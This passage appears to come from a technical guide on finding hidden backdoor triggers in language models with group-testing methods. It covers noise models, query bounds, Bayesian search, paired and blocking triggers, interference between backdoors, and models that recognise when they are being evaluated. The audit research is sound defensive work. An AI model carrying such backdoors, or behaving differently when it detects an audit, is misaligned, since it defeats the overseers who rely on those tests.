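Aldridge and colleagues describe several standard models of these errors. Each one gives the probability of a positive result from a pool with *ℓ* true triggers:

| Model | No trigger in the pool | *ℓ* ≥ 1 triggers in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flips | *ρ* | 1 − *ρ* |
| Misses only ("Z channel") | 0 | 1 − *ϑ* |
| False alarms only ("addition noise") | *φ* | 1 |
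| Independent misfires ("dilution noise") | 0 | 1 − *ϑ*^*ℓ* |
| Misfires and false alarms together | *φ* | 1 − (1 − *φ*)*ϑ*^*ℓ* |

With misses only, a pool that contains any triggers tests negative with probability *ϑ*, however many it contains. A second trigger makes a positive result more likely under independent misfires, because each trigger can fail separately. This second model is usually called "dilution noise", but it does not describe dilution, because the size of the pool itself has no effect.

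The appropriate noise model depends on the behaviour and the grader. If the trigger switches the response to French and a program identifies the language, false alarms should be rare, and independent misfires are a reasonable model. The last row is appropriate when a language model grades vaguely defined misconduct. Much of the theory assumes symmetric flips, which simplify the mathematics but are seldom realistic for language models.

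### How noise raises the minimum

The counting bound is easy to extend to symmetric flips. Once the auditor knows the true triggers, the results also reveal which tests were wrong. The *T* results must therefore contain enough information to identify both the triggers and the pattern of errors. The triggers take log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits and the errors take about *T* · h(*ρ*) bits, where h is the function that gave the information in a single test. Since *T* yes-or-no results contain at most *T* bits,

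*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*) / (1 − h(*ρ*)).

The denominator is the *capacity* of a test, the most information it can give about the triggers. At an error rate of 10%, h(0.1) is about 0.47, which leaves 0.53 bits per test. Dividing 59.5 bits by 0.53 gives the minimum of about 112 tests. This limit applies to adaptive searches as well as fixed designs, and a search that uses far fewer tests cannot be reliable.

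If the only errors are misses, the capacity is higher:

| Error rate | Bits per test, symmetric flips | Minimum tests | Bits per test, misses only | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 65 | 0.96 | 62 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 83 | 0.86 | 69 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 112 | 0.76 | 78 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 214 | 0.62 | 96 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 500 | 0.50 | 118 |
| 50% | 0 | impossible | 0.32 | 185 |

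Misses alone do less damage than errors in both directions, because a positive result still proves that the pool contains a trigger. An auditor could in principle find triggers that fire only half the time with about 185 tests, whereas results that are flipped half the time carry no information. If the only errors are false alarms, the minimum number of tests is the same as for misses at the same rate, because a negative result then proves that the pool contains no trigger.

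These minimums are hard to reach in practice. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) determined how many tests the two most common random designs need under symmetric flips, but left open whether a fast decoder could succeed with that few. Aldridge and colleagues describe a later design with a fast decoder that can, but they know of no attempt to implement it.

### How one missed trigger derails a halving search

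Binary splitting never returns to a candidate that it has cleared. Take the earlier list of eight candidates, with number 6 as the only trigger:

1. The pool {1, 2, 3, 4} correctly tests negative.
2. The pool {5, 6} should test positive, but the trigger misfires. The auditor clears both candidates.
3. Candidate 7 correctly tests negative, so the auditor concludes that the trigger is 8.

Testing candidate 8 alone would expose the mistake, but the auditor still wouldn't know which earlier result was wrong. A false negative in the opening test, which pools the whole list, is worse because the auditor stops after one query and reports that there are no triggers.

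The risk grows with the number of tests. At a symmetric error rate of 10%, the chance that 14 halving tests are all correct is 23%. For a full search with 76 tests, it is about 1 in 3,000.

### Repeating tests

The simplest remedy is to run each test several times and take a majority vote. If the errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three repeats and 0.9% with five. Over 76 tests, five repeats give only a 52% chance that every majority is right. To raise the chance above 99%, the auditor needs 13 repeats of each test, or up to 988 queries. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) points out that the auditor can stop repeating a test once the majority is settled. This reduces the total to roughly 590 queries, still more than five times the theoretical minimum.

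When nearly all the errors are misses, one positive result is enough to accept a trigger, and repeats are useful only after a negative. A trigger that fires 90% of the time will miss twice in a row only 1% of the time. One that fires 30% of the time needs 13 queries to bring the chance of missing every time down to about 1%. Majority voting is the wrong rule here because it would usually reject a trigger that fires 30% of the time.

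Correcting misses takes many extra tests because most pools test negative. In a first pass with 500 pools of 20, the chance of catching every trigger is 59% if each fires 90% of the time. Rerunning every negative pool raises this to 95% but almost doubles the number of tests. False alarms take fewer tests to correct, since even at a rate of 14% the auditor only has to recheck about 70 positive pools. When triggers are rare, it therefore makes sense to use a grader that flags too much in the first pass and a stricter one afterwards.

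If any single positive counts as proof, repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses, 100 repeats of a harmless pool produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model graders against 6,642 human labels of responses to attempts at bypassing a model's safety training, and found that the graders' accuracy often fell close to chance. It also found an inflated success rate for an attack that samples many responses and keeps the one graded most harmful, because each extra response gave the grader another chance to err. The paper recommends collecting several positive responses before counting a success.

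### Decoding a fixed design when some results are wrong

Ordinary COMP clears a candidate after one negative test, so a single misfire can remove a true trigger. Noisy COMP instead looks at the share of a candidate's tests that came back positive. With symmetric flips, it reports a candidate as a trigger if that share is at least

1 − *ρ*(1 + Δ),

where Δ sets how much bad luck the auditor allows for.

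Suppose *ρ* is 10% and the auditor uses 500 pools, with each candidate in 65 of them. About half of the pools contain a true trigger. Pools that include a given trigger test positive about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for pools that include a given ordinary candidate. If the auditor reports every candidate with at least 51 positives out of 65, there is at least a 96% chance that the whole list is classified correctly. This takes one round of queries and about half as many tests as repeating every halving test 13 times. The drawback is that each pool holds 1,300 candidates.

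The same idea works with small pools. Suppose the auditor randomly divides the list into pools of 20, three separate times, and the triggers fire 90% of the time with no false alarms. Each trigger then has a 97% chance of testing positive at least twice, and only about two ordinary candidates will also do so. Requiring just one positive raises the chance of catching each trigger to 99.9%, but leaves about 250 ordinary candidates to retest. The first pass takes 1,500 queries with either threshold.

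Noisy COMP judges each candidate separately and ignores what the other members of a pool could explain. *Belief propagation* takes them into account:

1. Every candidate starts with the same probability of being a trigger, *k*/*n*, or 0.05% in the running case.
2. For each test, the program calculates how much the result should change the odds of each member, given the current probabilities of the others in the pool.
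3. It combines these changes across all of a candidate's tests to get a new probability. When it returns to a test, it leaves out that test's own earlier contribution, so as not to count it twice.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, typically about ten times, and reports the candidates whose final probability is above 50%.

If each trigger independently fails to fire in 10% of tests and there are no false alarms, a negative test divides each pool member's odds of being a trigger by ten. The effect of a positive test depends on the rest of the pool. In a pool of 20 untested candidates, it multiplies each member's odds by about 106, raising the probability from 0.05% to 5%. If another member is already almost certain to be a trigger, the odds rise by only a tenth, because that member already explains the result.

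Aldridge and colleagues compared decoders in simulations with 500 items, ten of them defective, where each test result had a 5% chance of being flipped, whether positive or negative. Belief propagation needed the fewest tests. Linear programming, which looks for a small set of defective items that requires few results to be wrong, needed slightly more. A noisy version of DD needed clearly more, and noisy COMP needed the most. There is less theory showing when the two best methods work than there is for the other two.

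Belief propagation is only approximate when candidates share several pools, because the same evidence can return to a candidate through other pools. In *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing using Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design*, Cuturi, Teboul and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities from belief propagation sometimes oscillated instead of settling. An auditor should therefore retest the reported candidates individually.

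### Keeping a probability for every candidate

In an adaptive search, the auditor can update the probabilities after every result and use them to choose the next pool. The auditor never rules out a candidate permanently, so later results can correct an earlier error.

Return to the eight candidates, with exactly one trigger and a 10% chance that any result is wrong. Each candidate starts at 12.5%. After the pool {1, 2, 3, 4} tests negative, its members fall to 2.5% each and the other four rise to 22.5%. Then {5, 6} tests negative because candidate 6 misfires. By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of a negative result if that candidate were the trigger:

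- Candidates 5 and 6 were in the pool, so each gets 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.0225.
- Candidates 7 and 8 were not, so each gets 0.225 × 0.9 = 0.2025.
- Candidates 1 to 4 were not in it either, so each gets 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225.

These eight numbers add up to 0.54. Dividing each by 0.54 gives 37.5% for candidates 7 and 8 and 4.2% for each of the rest. Plain halving would have ruled out candidate 6 at this point, but here it still has a 4.2% probability.

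For the next pool, Cuturi and colleagues choose the one whose result will provide the most information on average. With symmetric errors this is the pool whose chance of containing a trigger is closest to 50%. The pool {1, 2, 5, 7} fits exactly, since 3 × 4.2% + 37.5% = 50%. If every later result is correct, the search continues like this:

| Test | Pool | Result | Leading candidates | Probability of candidate 6 |
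|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | negative | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 5, 6 | negative (wrong) | 7, 8 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | negative | 8 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 8 | negative | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 18.8% |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | positive | 3, 6 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | positive | 6 | 67.5% |
| 7 | 6 | positive | 6 | 94.9% |
| 8 | 6 | positive | 6 | 99.4% |

The search recovers from the error without identifying which result was wrong. When misses are the only errors, the best pool has a slightly lower chance of containing a trigger, about 46% for a firing rate of 90% and 40% for a firing rate of 50%. The method also allows error rates to vary with pool size, so an auditor who has measured dilution can include it.

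Tracking several triggers at once is difficult because an exact calculation needs a probability for every possible set of triggers. Cuturi and colleagues put the practical limit at about 25 candidates, which have 33 million possible sets. For longer lists, they keep and update a large weighted sample of plausible sets. In their simulations, this method beat both adaptive and fixed alternatives.

Teo and Scarlett avoid the problem by ordering the candidates and searching for the *first* trigger. A pool of candidates 1 to *i* then tests whether the first trigger is at position *i* or earlier. The auditor needs only one probability per position, plus one for there being no trigger. Their full method divides the list into about *k* parts, tests each part repeatedly for a trigger, and runs this noisy binary search on the parts that appear to contain one. After finding a trigger, it removes that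 candidate and checks the part again. In simulations with 500 items, ten defective items and 5% flips, the simplest version used significantly fewer tests than fixed designs with belief propagation or linear programming.

Google uses a similar Bayesian search to find the code change that broke a software test when the test sometimes fails at random. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, compared this search with ordinary bisection on more than 13,000 breakages and found it more accurate. Rerunning tests during bisection improved accuracy only up to a point, while the computation required kept rising in proportion to the number of reruns. The Bayesian search also allows unequal starting probabilities, which at Google depend partly on how closely a change is connected to the failing test. An auditor could likewise assign higher starting probabilities to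 suspicious candidates.

All of these calculations need error rates. An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate from control pools, but the firing rate of an unknown trigger is harder to guess. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) is a software tool that searches for a code change that altered the probability of a failure, even when both the old and new probabilities are unknown. An auditor could use the same approach to estimate the firing rate during the search, though this would take some extra queries.

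### Why repeats of one prompt can share an error

The figures for repeated tests assume that each repeat is an independent chance to get the right answer. If the auditor turns off random sampling, every repeat gives practically the same response and adds nothing. Even with sampling on, the repeats share the same wording, order and neighbouring candidates, any of which may stop the trigger from firing.

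One Llama-2 backdoor fired only 18% of the time when its trigger was at the end of the prompt. If a pool has the trigger there, three repeats of the same query will all miss the backdoor about 55% of the time. Three queries that put the trigger at the start, middle and end respectively would all miss it only 11% of the time.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variation in benchmark scores into *prediction noise*, which comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeats reduces only prediction noise. In comparisons between pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger, so repeats were well worth running. That result applies to averages over hundreds of questions, whereas an auditor searching for triggers needs the right answer for each pool. If a pool suppresses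 its trigger, repeating the test on that pool will not reveal it.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also argues against testing a model with one wording per question, because good average accuracy can hide answers that change with the phrasing. But rewording a question doesn't guarantee an independent test. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares 42 models' responses to 30 prompts and to paraphrases of them. Average similarity on its scale was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases, so rewording made responses only slightly more varied.

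It is therefore better to vary the request, the order of the candidates and the other members of the pool between repeats. Each candidate's wording should stay exactly the same, since a reworded phrase may no longer be the trigger.

Rerunning a grader can also repeat its error. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the grader called the refusal unsafe, and did so again in three reruns. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the grader's rules, the verdict changed to safe. The reruns had therefore given no better evidence than the first verdict alone. A second grader, or a person, is a more useful check on a positive pool than another run of the same grader.

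### Stopping when the results look convincing

Auditors rarely fix the number of queries in advance. They look at the results, pursue a suspicious pool and stop when the evidence seems strong enough. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. A *p*-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the model is harmless, and a 5% threshold limits false findings only if the auditor chose the sample size beforehand. An auditor who checks the *p*-value after every query and continues until it falls below 5% will eventually get a significant result from a harmless model.

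*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the *p*-value with a running total, like the winnings from a series of fair bets. The auditor starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the model is fine. If the claim is true, no betting strategy can increase the expected total, so the probability that the total ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, no matter when the auditor stops. For *α* = 5%, the auditor can report a finding once the total reaches 20.

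Suppose the claim in a trigger search is that a pool tests positive at most 5% of the time, and the auditor bets that the true rate is 50%. A positive result multiplies the total by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and a negative result multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. One positive result brings the total to 10, which is not enough to stop. A positive, a negative and another positive bring it to about 53, which is enough.

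A single bet carried through a long search would soon be worthless, because each of the hundreds of ordinary pools would cut it almost in half. One solution that Zhou and colleagues describe is to divide the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so that some money is left when the auditor reaches a real weakness. An auditor with 500 pools could similarly put 1/500 of a unit on each. Four positive results in a row on one pool would then multiply its stake by 10,000 and bring the total to 20. The guarantee covers only chance errors. If a harmless pool confuses the grader every time, its true false-alarm rate is far above 5%, and the bet will win even though there is no trigger.

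Deciding that a model has passed is harder. Zhou and colleagues set up a second bet against the claim that the auditor's own strategy will eventually find a failure. They prove that no valid test of this claim can do better than chance before a budget of *m* observations runs out, because the strategy might still succeed later. The auditor chooses *m* in advance and starts the second bet only after *m* observations. If that bet reaches 1/*α* first, the model passes this particular audit.

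A model can pass an audit because the auditor didn't search where its weakness lies. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a model that did worse on chemistry questions, especially advanced ones. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with only 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan beforehand often missed the weakness and passed the model. The experiments also counted a weakness only if it affected at least 5% of inputs. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase affects far fewer, so a model with such a backdoor could easily get a valid pass if auditors sampled ordinary prompts.

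## Triggers that combine, cancel or share machinery

Repeating tests and reshuffling pools can correct errors that come from chance, but they help little when the candidates in a pool affect each other. Two phrases may work only as a pair, one phrase may block another, or two hidden behaviours may compete for the same response. The OR rule then fails systematically, and a decoder that relies on it gives wrong answers. Near-copies of a trigger are a milder problem. The OR rule still holds, but true triggers come in clusters, which ordinary pools handle badly.

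### Behaviours that need two keys

A *conjunction* is a hidden behaviour that needs two or more candidates, called *keys*, together. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes backdoors that spread their keys over different parts of the prompt and look harmless when any key is missing. An example in *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, needs both "Asian" and "#election24#".

Suppose candidates 3 and 6 on the list of eight are the two keys. The whole list tests positive. The pool {1, 2, 3, 4} tests negative because it lacks 6, so a halving search clears 3. Then {5, 6} tests negative because it lacks 3, and {7} tests negative too. The auditor concludes that the trigger is 8, which does nothing. If the auditor had also tested {5, 6, 7, 8}, both halves of the positive list would have tested negative. COMP fails in the same way because it clears 3 if even one pool contains 3 without 6.

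*Hidden-graph search* is the group-testing model that fits triggers that work in pairs. Each candidate is a point, and a line joins two points if they set off a behaviour together. A pool tests positive exactly when it contains both ends of at least one line. Ta and Scarlett (2025) stress in *A Fast Binary Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Erdős–Rényi Graphs* that a negative test therefore rules out only pairs of candidates, not any single candidate.

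An adaptive search can still find a pair cheaply if it extends the pool instead of splitting it:

1. {1, 2, 3, 4} tests negative, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} tests positive and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} tests negative. Candidate 6 therefore completes a pair.
2. The auditor keeps 6 in the pool and searches for its partner. {1, 2, 6} tests negative and {1, 2, 3, 6} tests positive, so the partner is 3.

This takes six tests, including the opening test of the whole list. On a list of 10,000, finding each key takes at most 14 tests, so the total is at most 29 with the opening test. There are 49,995,000 possible pairs, so the counting bound is 26 tests.

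Finding several pairs is harder because a key may have more than one partner, so the auditor can't drop it once found. Ta and Scarlett cite an adaptive method that needs about *k* log₂(*N*/*k*) tests plus a small multiple of *k*, where *k* is now the number of true pairs and *N* the number of possible ones. For five pairs among 10,000 candidate keys, the main term is 116 tests. The number of tests rises only gradually when conjunctions have more than two keys. *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) gives a method that finds *k* sets of up to *ℓ* keys in about *kℓ* log₂ *n* tests, or roughly 200 for five sets of three.

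### Why fixed designs pay more for pairs

In *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries*, Abasi and Bshouty (2018) proved that a fixed design can need on the order of *k*² log *n* tests to find *k* pairs, even if the auditor accepts a moderate chance of error. In their proof, one member of a group of *k*/2 candidates (the hub) forms a pair with every other member and with *k*/2 candidates outside the group. Any pool that contains the hub and another member tests positive, so only pools that contain the hub and no other member reveal anything about its partners outside the group. Finding those partners takes on the order of *k* log *n* such pools. An adaptive search can find the hub first, but an auditor who must choose all the pools beforehand doesn't know which member is the hub, and so needs that many pools for each of the *k*/2 members.

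The penalty shrinks with a second round of tests and disappears with a third. If the auditor knows *k* and accepts a small chance of error, Abasi and Bshouty's methods need on the order of *k*^(4/3) log *n* tests in two rounds and *k* log *n* in three. The penalty also disappears if the pairs are scattered at random, because few of them then share a key. Ta and Scarlett's fixed design then needs only on the order of *k* log *n* tests.

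When there are only a few pairs, their arrangement matters less than these formulas imply. With five separate pairs among 10,000 candidates, about 260 random pools reduce the expected number of wrongly suspected pairs to one. If all five pairs share a key, the same reduction takes about 600 pools. But each pool for the separate pairs contains about 4,100 candidates, which may be far more than a prompt can hold without dilution.

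A limit on pool size is the real obstacle, and it affects adaptive searches too. To rule out every pair, the auditor has to put the two members of each pair into the same pool at least once. A pool of *m* candidates contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, which gives these minimums for a list of 10,000:

| Largest pool allowed | Tests needed to include every candidate | Tests needed to include every pair |
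|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | at least 263,132 |
| 100 | 100 | at least 10,100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | at least 101 |

With pools of 100, ruling out pairs takes more tests than trying every candidate alone, although trying candidates alone would find no conjunctions. Knowing something about one of the keys helps a great deal. If one key is known to be among 50 situations, which the auditor describes one at a time in the system prompt, and the other is a phrase in the user's message, pools of 20 phrases cover every combination in about 25,000 tests.

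### Behaviours that need enough evidence

Some behaviours may require a certain number of triggers rather than a particular pair. For example, a model might change its behaviour once a prompt contains any two signs of an audit. This is *threshold group testing*, in which a pool tests positive if it contains at least *γ* true triggers. Unlike the threshold for dilution, *γ* is a number of triggers, not a share of the pool. When *γ* is 2, testing candidates one at a time finds nothing, and COMP wrongly rules out any true trigger that appears in a pool without another.

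The auditor can fix this by adding known clues. If *γ* is 2 and every prompt already contains one known sign of an audit, a pool needs only one more to give a positive result, so the OR rule holds again. By varying the number of known clues, the auditor can choose the threshold for each test. The counting bound stays the same, so finding five clues among 10,000 candidates still takes at least 60 tests. However, *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) proves that for long lists with fairly many true triggers, a fixed design that mixes thresholds can need fewer tests than the best design under the OR rule.

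Real AI models probably don't switch behaviour at an exact number of triggers. Tran and colleagues describe an older group-testing model by Peter Damaschke in which a pool is always negative with up to *ℓ* triggers, always positive with *u* or more, and unpredictable in between. If any whole number lies between *ℓ* and *u*, no search can guarantee an exact answer. At best, a search can guarantee that it wrongly flags at most *u* − *ℓ* − 1 candidates and misses at most that many triggers.

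### Finding interactions inside a positive prompt

Methods for explaining language models' outputs address a closely related problem, which is finding the combinations of words that produced a given response. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although only the combination is positive. SPEX hides many subsets of the prompt, records how the output changes, and looks for a small number of word sets that explain the changes. It uses an error-correcting code to choose the subsets, so it doesn't have to try every combination and can handle prompts with about 1,000 parts.

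It still needs many queries, about 20,000 for a prompt with 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They send randomly masked prompts to the model, train a set of decision trees to imitate its outputs, and read the important combinations from the trees. The method relies on important combinations containing smaller combinations that also matter, which was true more than 80% of the time in their tests on film reviews and image captions.

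A two-key trigger whose keys do nothing alone might seem to break this condition, but it doesn't. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if the first and second key are present and 0 if not, so that the behaviour appears when *ab* = 1. Both methods describe outputs in terms of *u* = 1 − 2*a* and *v* = 1 − 2*b*, which gives

*ab* = ¼(1 − *u* − *v* + *uv*).

The single-key terms are as large as the pair term. Each key has a clear average effect because random masking leaves its partner in place half the time.

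If a single pair in a positive pool of 100 candidates causes the behaviour, and each test gives a clear yes-or-no result, an auditor can usually identify the pair with about 40 queries instead of thousands. About a quarter of random half-sized subsets contain both members of the pair, and only those test positive. Forty such queries give about ten positives, and an ordinary candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in all ten. The methods that need thousands of queries are better suited to graded outputs and many overlapping interactions. They all start from a prompt that already produces the behaviour, so they can't help find the first positive pool.

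### Candidates that block a trigger

An *inhibitor* is a pool member that stops a trigger from working. Suppose that, in the list of eight, candidate 6 switches the response to French and candidate 8 is the sentence "Reply only in English." The whole list tests negative, so an adaptive search stops after one query and reports no triggers. The fixed design with pools {5, 6, 7, 8}, {3, 4, 7, 8} and {2, 4, 6, 8} gives three negatives, because 8 is in every pool. Three negatives is the pattern for candidate 1, so the auditor wrongly identifies 1 as the trigger and rules out 6.

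*Two Models of Nonadaptive Group Testing for Designing Screening Experiments* (2014) gives the rule for tests with inhibitors. If *K* is the set of true triggers and *I* is the set of inhibitors, a pool tests positive exactly when it contains a member of *K* and no member of *I*. A negative result therefore rules out no candidate, since the pool may contain both a trigger and an inhibitor. A positive result is more informative than it would be without inhibitors, because it also shows that no member of the pool is an inhibitor.

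An adaptive search can use this. Suppose five of 10,000 candidates are triggers, another five are inhibitors, and every inhibitor blocks every trigger.

1. The auditor tries random pools of about 1,300. Each has a 25% chance of testing positive, so a positive result takes four tests on average.
2. That pool contains no inhibitors, so ordinary halving finds a trigger in about 11 tests.
3. The auditor adds this trigger to every further pool. A negative result now means that the pool contains an inhibitor, and binary splitting finds all five in at most 76 tests.
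4. With the inhibitors gone, the OR rule holds, and the other four triggers take at most 61 tests.

The total is about 150 tests, roughly twice as many as without inhibitors. To find an inhibitor that blocks only one behaviour, the auditor needs a known trigger for that behaviour.

Fixed designs have to identify triggers by how often the pools containing them test positive. With random pools of 1,300, pools with a given trigger test positive 50% of the time, those with a given ordinary candidate 25%, and those with a given inhibitor never. Telling triggers from ordinary candidates across a whole list takes roughly 1,800 tests, compared with 200 for COMP when there are no inhibitors. More inhibitors greatly increase the number of tests, because pools must then be small enough to avoid them, and small pools rarely contain a trigger. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Ganesan, Ebrahimi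 and colleagues, 2014) gives a method that needs on the order of *k* log *n* tests if inhibitors are about as rare as triggers, but (*r*²/*k*) log *n* if the number of inhibitors, *r*, is much larger than *k*.

*A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (2018) also covers inhibitors that work only in large enough numbers or in particular combinations. For example, a model may refuse a request that contains ten suspicious phrases but answer a request that contains only one.

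### Pools that look like a test

The odd look of a pooled prompt may itself act as an inhibitor. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that frontier models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. Evaluations lose their validity if models then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained activation probes to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six models, and at the best layer the probes reached an AUC above 0.7 in all six. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being evaluated.

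A list of a thousand unrelated phrases is probably easier to recognise as a test than an ordinary request. If a hidden behaviour appears only when the model sees no sign of testing, every pool will test negative. Removing individual candidates won't help, because the layout causes the false negatives. The auditor has to use smaller pools, or work the candidates into documents that resemble real use. Conversely, a model that misbehaves when it detects an audit may do so in every pool, including pools with no true trigger.

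An auditor with white-box access could use a probe for evaluation awareness to compare layouts and choose the one that scores lowest. The measurement should come from the suspect model itself. *EvalDetectBench* found that prompts that were chosen for revealing evaluation awareness well in one model could work barely better than chance in others.

### Two behaviours and one response

Two triggers in the same pool may both take effect, but the response may show only one of the behaviours. Suppose candidate 3 makes the model refuse and candidate 6 makes it answer in French. A pool containing both produces a refusal in English. If the grader looks for any hidden behaviour, the OR rule still holds, and the auditor finds 3, removes it from the list and then finds 6. But if the grader checks only for French, candidate 3 is an inhibitor. Every pool containing it scores negative, so COMP will probably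 clear 6.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found signs of such competition in *Backdoor4Good*. They planted four harmless backdoors, which made a model refuse harmful requests, start with a set style of greeting, give a fixed statement of its identity, or unlock restricted answers. With all four in one model, the backdoors still fired almost every time in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the backdoor that unlocked restricted answers fired 82% of the time on its own, but substantially less often when the other three were present. They conclude that stronger behaviours can override weaker ones. It is unclear from their description whether several triggers appeared in the same test prompt, so the experiment is better evidence of competition between backdoors in a model's weights than between triggers pooled in one prompt.

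Tropical group testing fits well if behaviours have a fixed order of strength, since each test shows the strongest behaviour present. The auditor should then record which behaviour appeared instead of just a positive or negative. With five triggers that produce five different behaviours of known rank, each test has six possible results. Aldridge and colleagues' counting formula for tropical tests then gives a minimum of 26 tests instead of 60, even though the auditor also learns which trigger causes which behaviour.

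Some behaviours can appear together without competing. A response can be both in French and in capitals, so checks for language and letter case can run as separate searches on the same responses. Other behaviours might cancel each other out. A trigger for cheerful text and one for gloomy text could together produce an unremarkable paragraph, which even a grader looking for any hidden behaviour would score as negative.

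### Testing whole families of candidates

Near-copies of a trigger often work too, as do some fragments. Suppose the list of 10,000 phrases consists of 500 families, each with 20 versions of one phrase, and every version in five of the families triggers the behaviour. The auditor expects five triggers, but the list contains 100. If each random pool holds a sixth of the list, practically every pool will test positive, and COMP will clear no phrases.

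The solution is to test each family's members together, as one item. Repeated binary splitting finds five families among 500 in at most 51 tests. Testing each member of those families individually takes another 100, so at most 151 tests identify all 100 triggers. If the triggers were unrelated, the counting bound would be 804 tests.

Grouping also helps when pools can hold only 20 candidates. Dorfman's scheme starts with 500 tests whether or not the auditor groups the versions by family. If the versions are scattered at random, about 91 pools test positive and need about 1,820 retests. With one family per pool, only five pools test positive and need 100 retests.

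Using one representative per family saves even more space, but it misses the family if that version does not fire. Two or three quite different versions per family may be a good compromise.

Families don't always have clear boundaries. *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (Li, Chai and Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem for diseases, using only a map of who has been in contact with whom. Li, Chai and Zhang choose people who are far apart on the map as centres of the pools, then give each person a higher chance of joining pools with nearby centres. They prove that, under mild conditions, this clears healthy people more often than random pools do. An auditor could build a similar map by linking phrases with similar wording or meaning, but it would help only if the model treats those phrases as similar.

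### What removing one backdoor does to others

Triggers can also be connected through the parts of the network they use. Bouger and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they planted backdoors in six models and then removed them one at a time. For each removal, they trained a copy of the model for 20 steps on web texts, inserting one trigger into 1% of the texts but keeping the normal continuation, which taught the model to ignore that trigger. They trained a control copy on the same kind of text with no triggers. They then added each of the eight triggers in turn to the end of 1,000 fresh texts and measured how often it fired.

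Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors suppressed the French one, while removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The control copy kept its backdoors, so forgetting during extra training doesn't explain the effect. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the language backdoors, and vice versa, even though only the language backdoors date from Gaperon's original training.

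Most effects worked in both directions, except with the two fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing them weakened some backdoors of other types, but they still fired almost every time when other types were removed.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how each removal changed the model's activations. A removal tended to disable a second backdoor if it changed the activations in much the same way as removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the difference in activation changes and the second backdoor's remaining firing rate was 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in exactly the same order. The firing rate usually stayed high until the changes became similar enough, then fell sharply.

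The triggers in the main experiments were all sequences of three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that format. In one test where the researchers replaced the trigger for cheerful text with ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor still weakened the French one.

None of this shows what happens when two triggers appear in the same prompt, because every test text contained only one. Triggers that use the same parts of a network might reinforce each other, compete or work without affecting each other. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that backdoors also share attention heads with ordinary language processing, so overlap alone doesn't imply interference. Still, the study suggests that an auditor who finds a trigger should take it off the list but leave the model unchanged until the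 search is over. Training the model to ignore that trigger could suppress others the auditor hasn't found, and later negative results would then be weak evidence about the original model.

### Control tests for the OR rule

The OR rule makes a simple prediction about merged pools. If the auditor combines two pools, the result should be positive exactly when at least one of them was positive. Every pool is a combination of single candidates, so if this holds for all pools, the OR rule holds too. Each kind of failure has its own control test:

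| Suspected problem | Control test | Result that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction or threshold | Merge two negative pools | The merged pool is positive |
| Inhibitor | Add a known trigger to a negative pool | The known behaviour doesn't appear |
| Pool looks like a test | Put a known trigger into a control pool and into an ordinary request | It fires only in the ordinary request |
| Competition | Put two known triggers into one prompt, in both orders | Only one behaviour appears, or neither |
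| Clusters | Test near-copies of a known trigger alone | Several of them fire |

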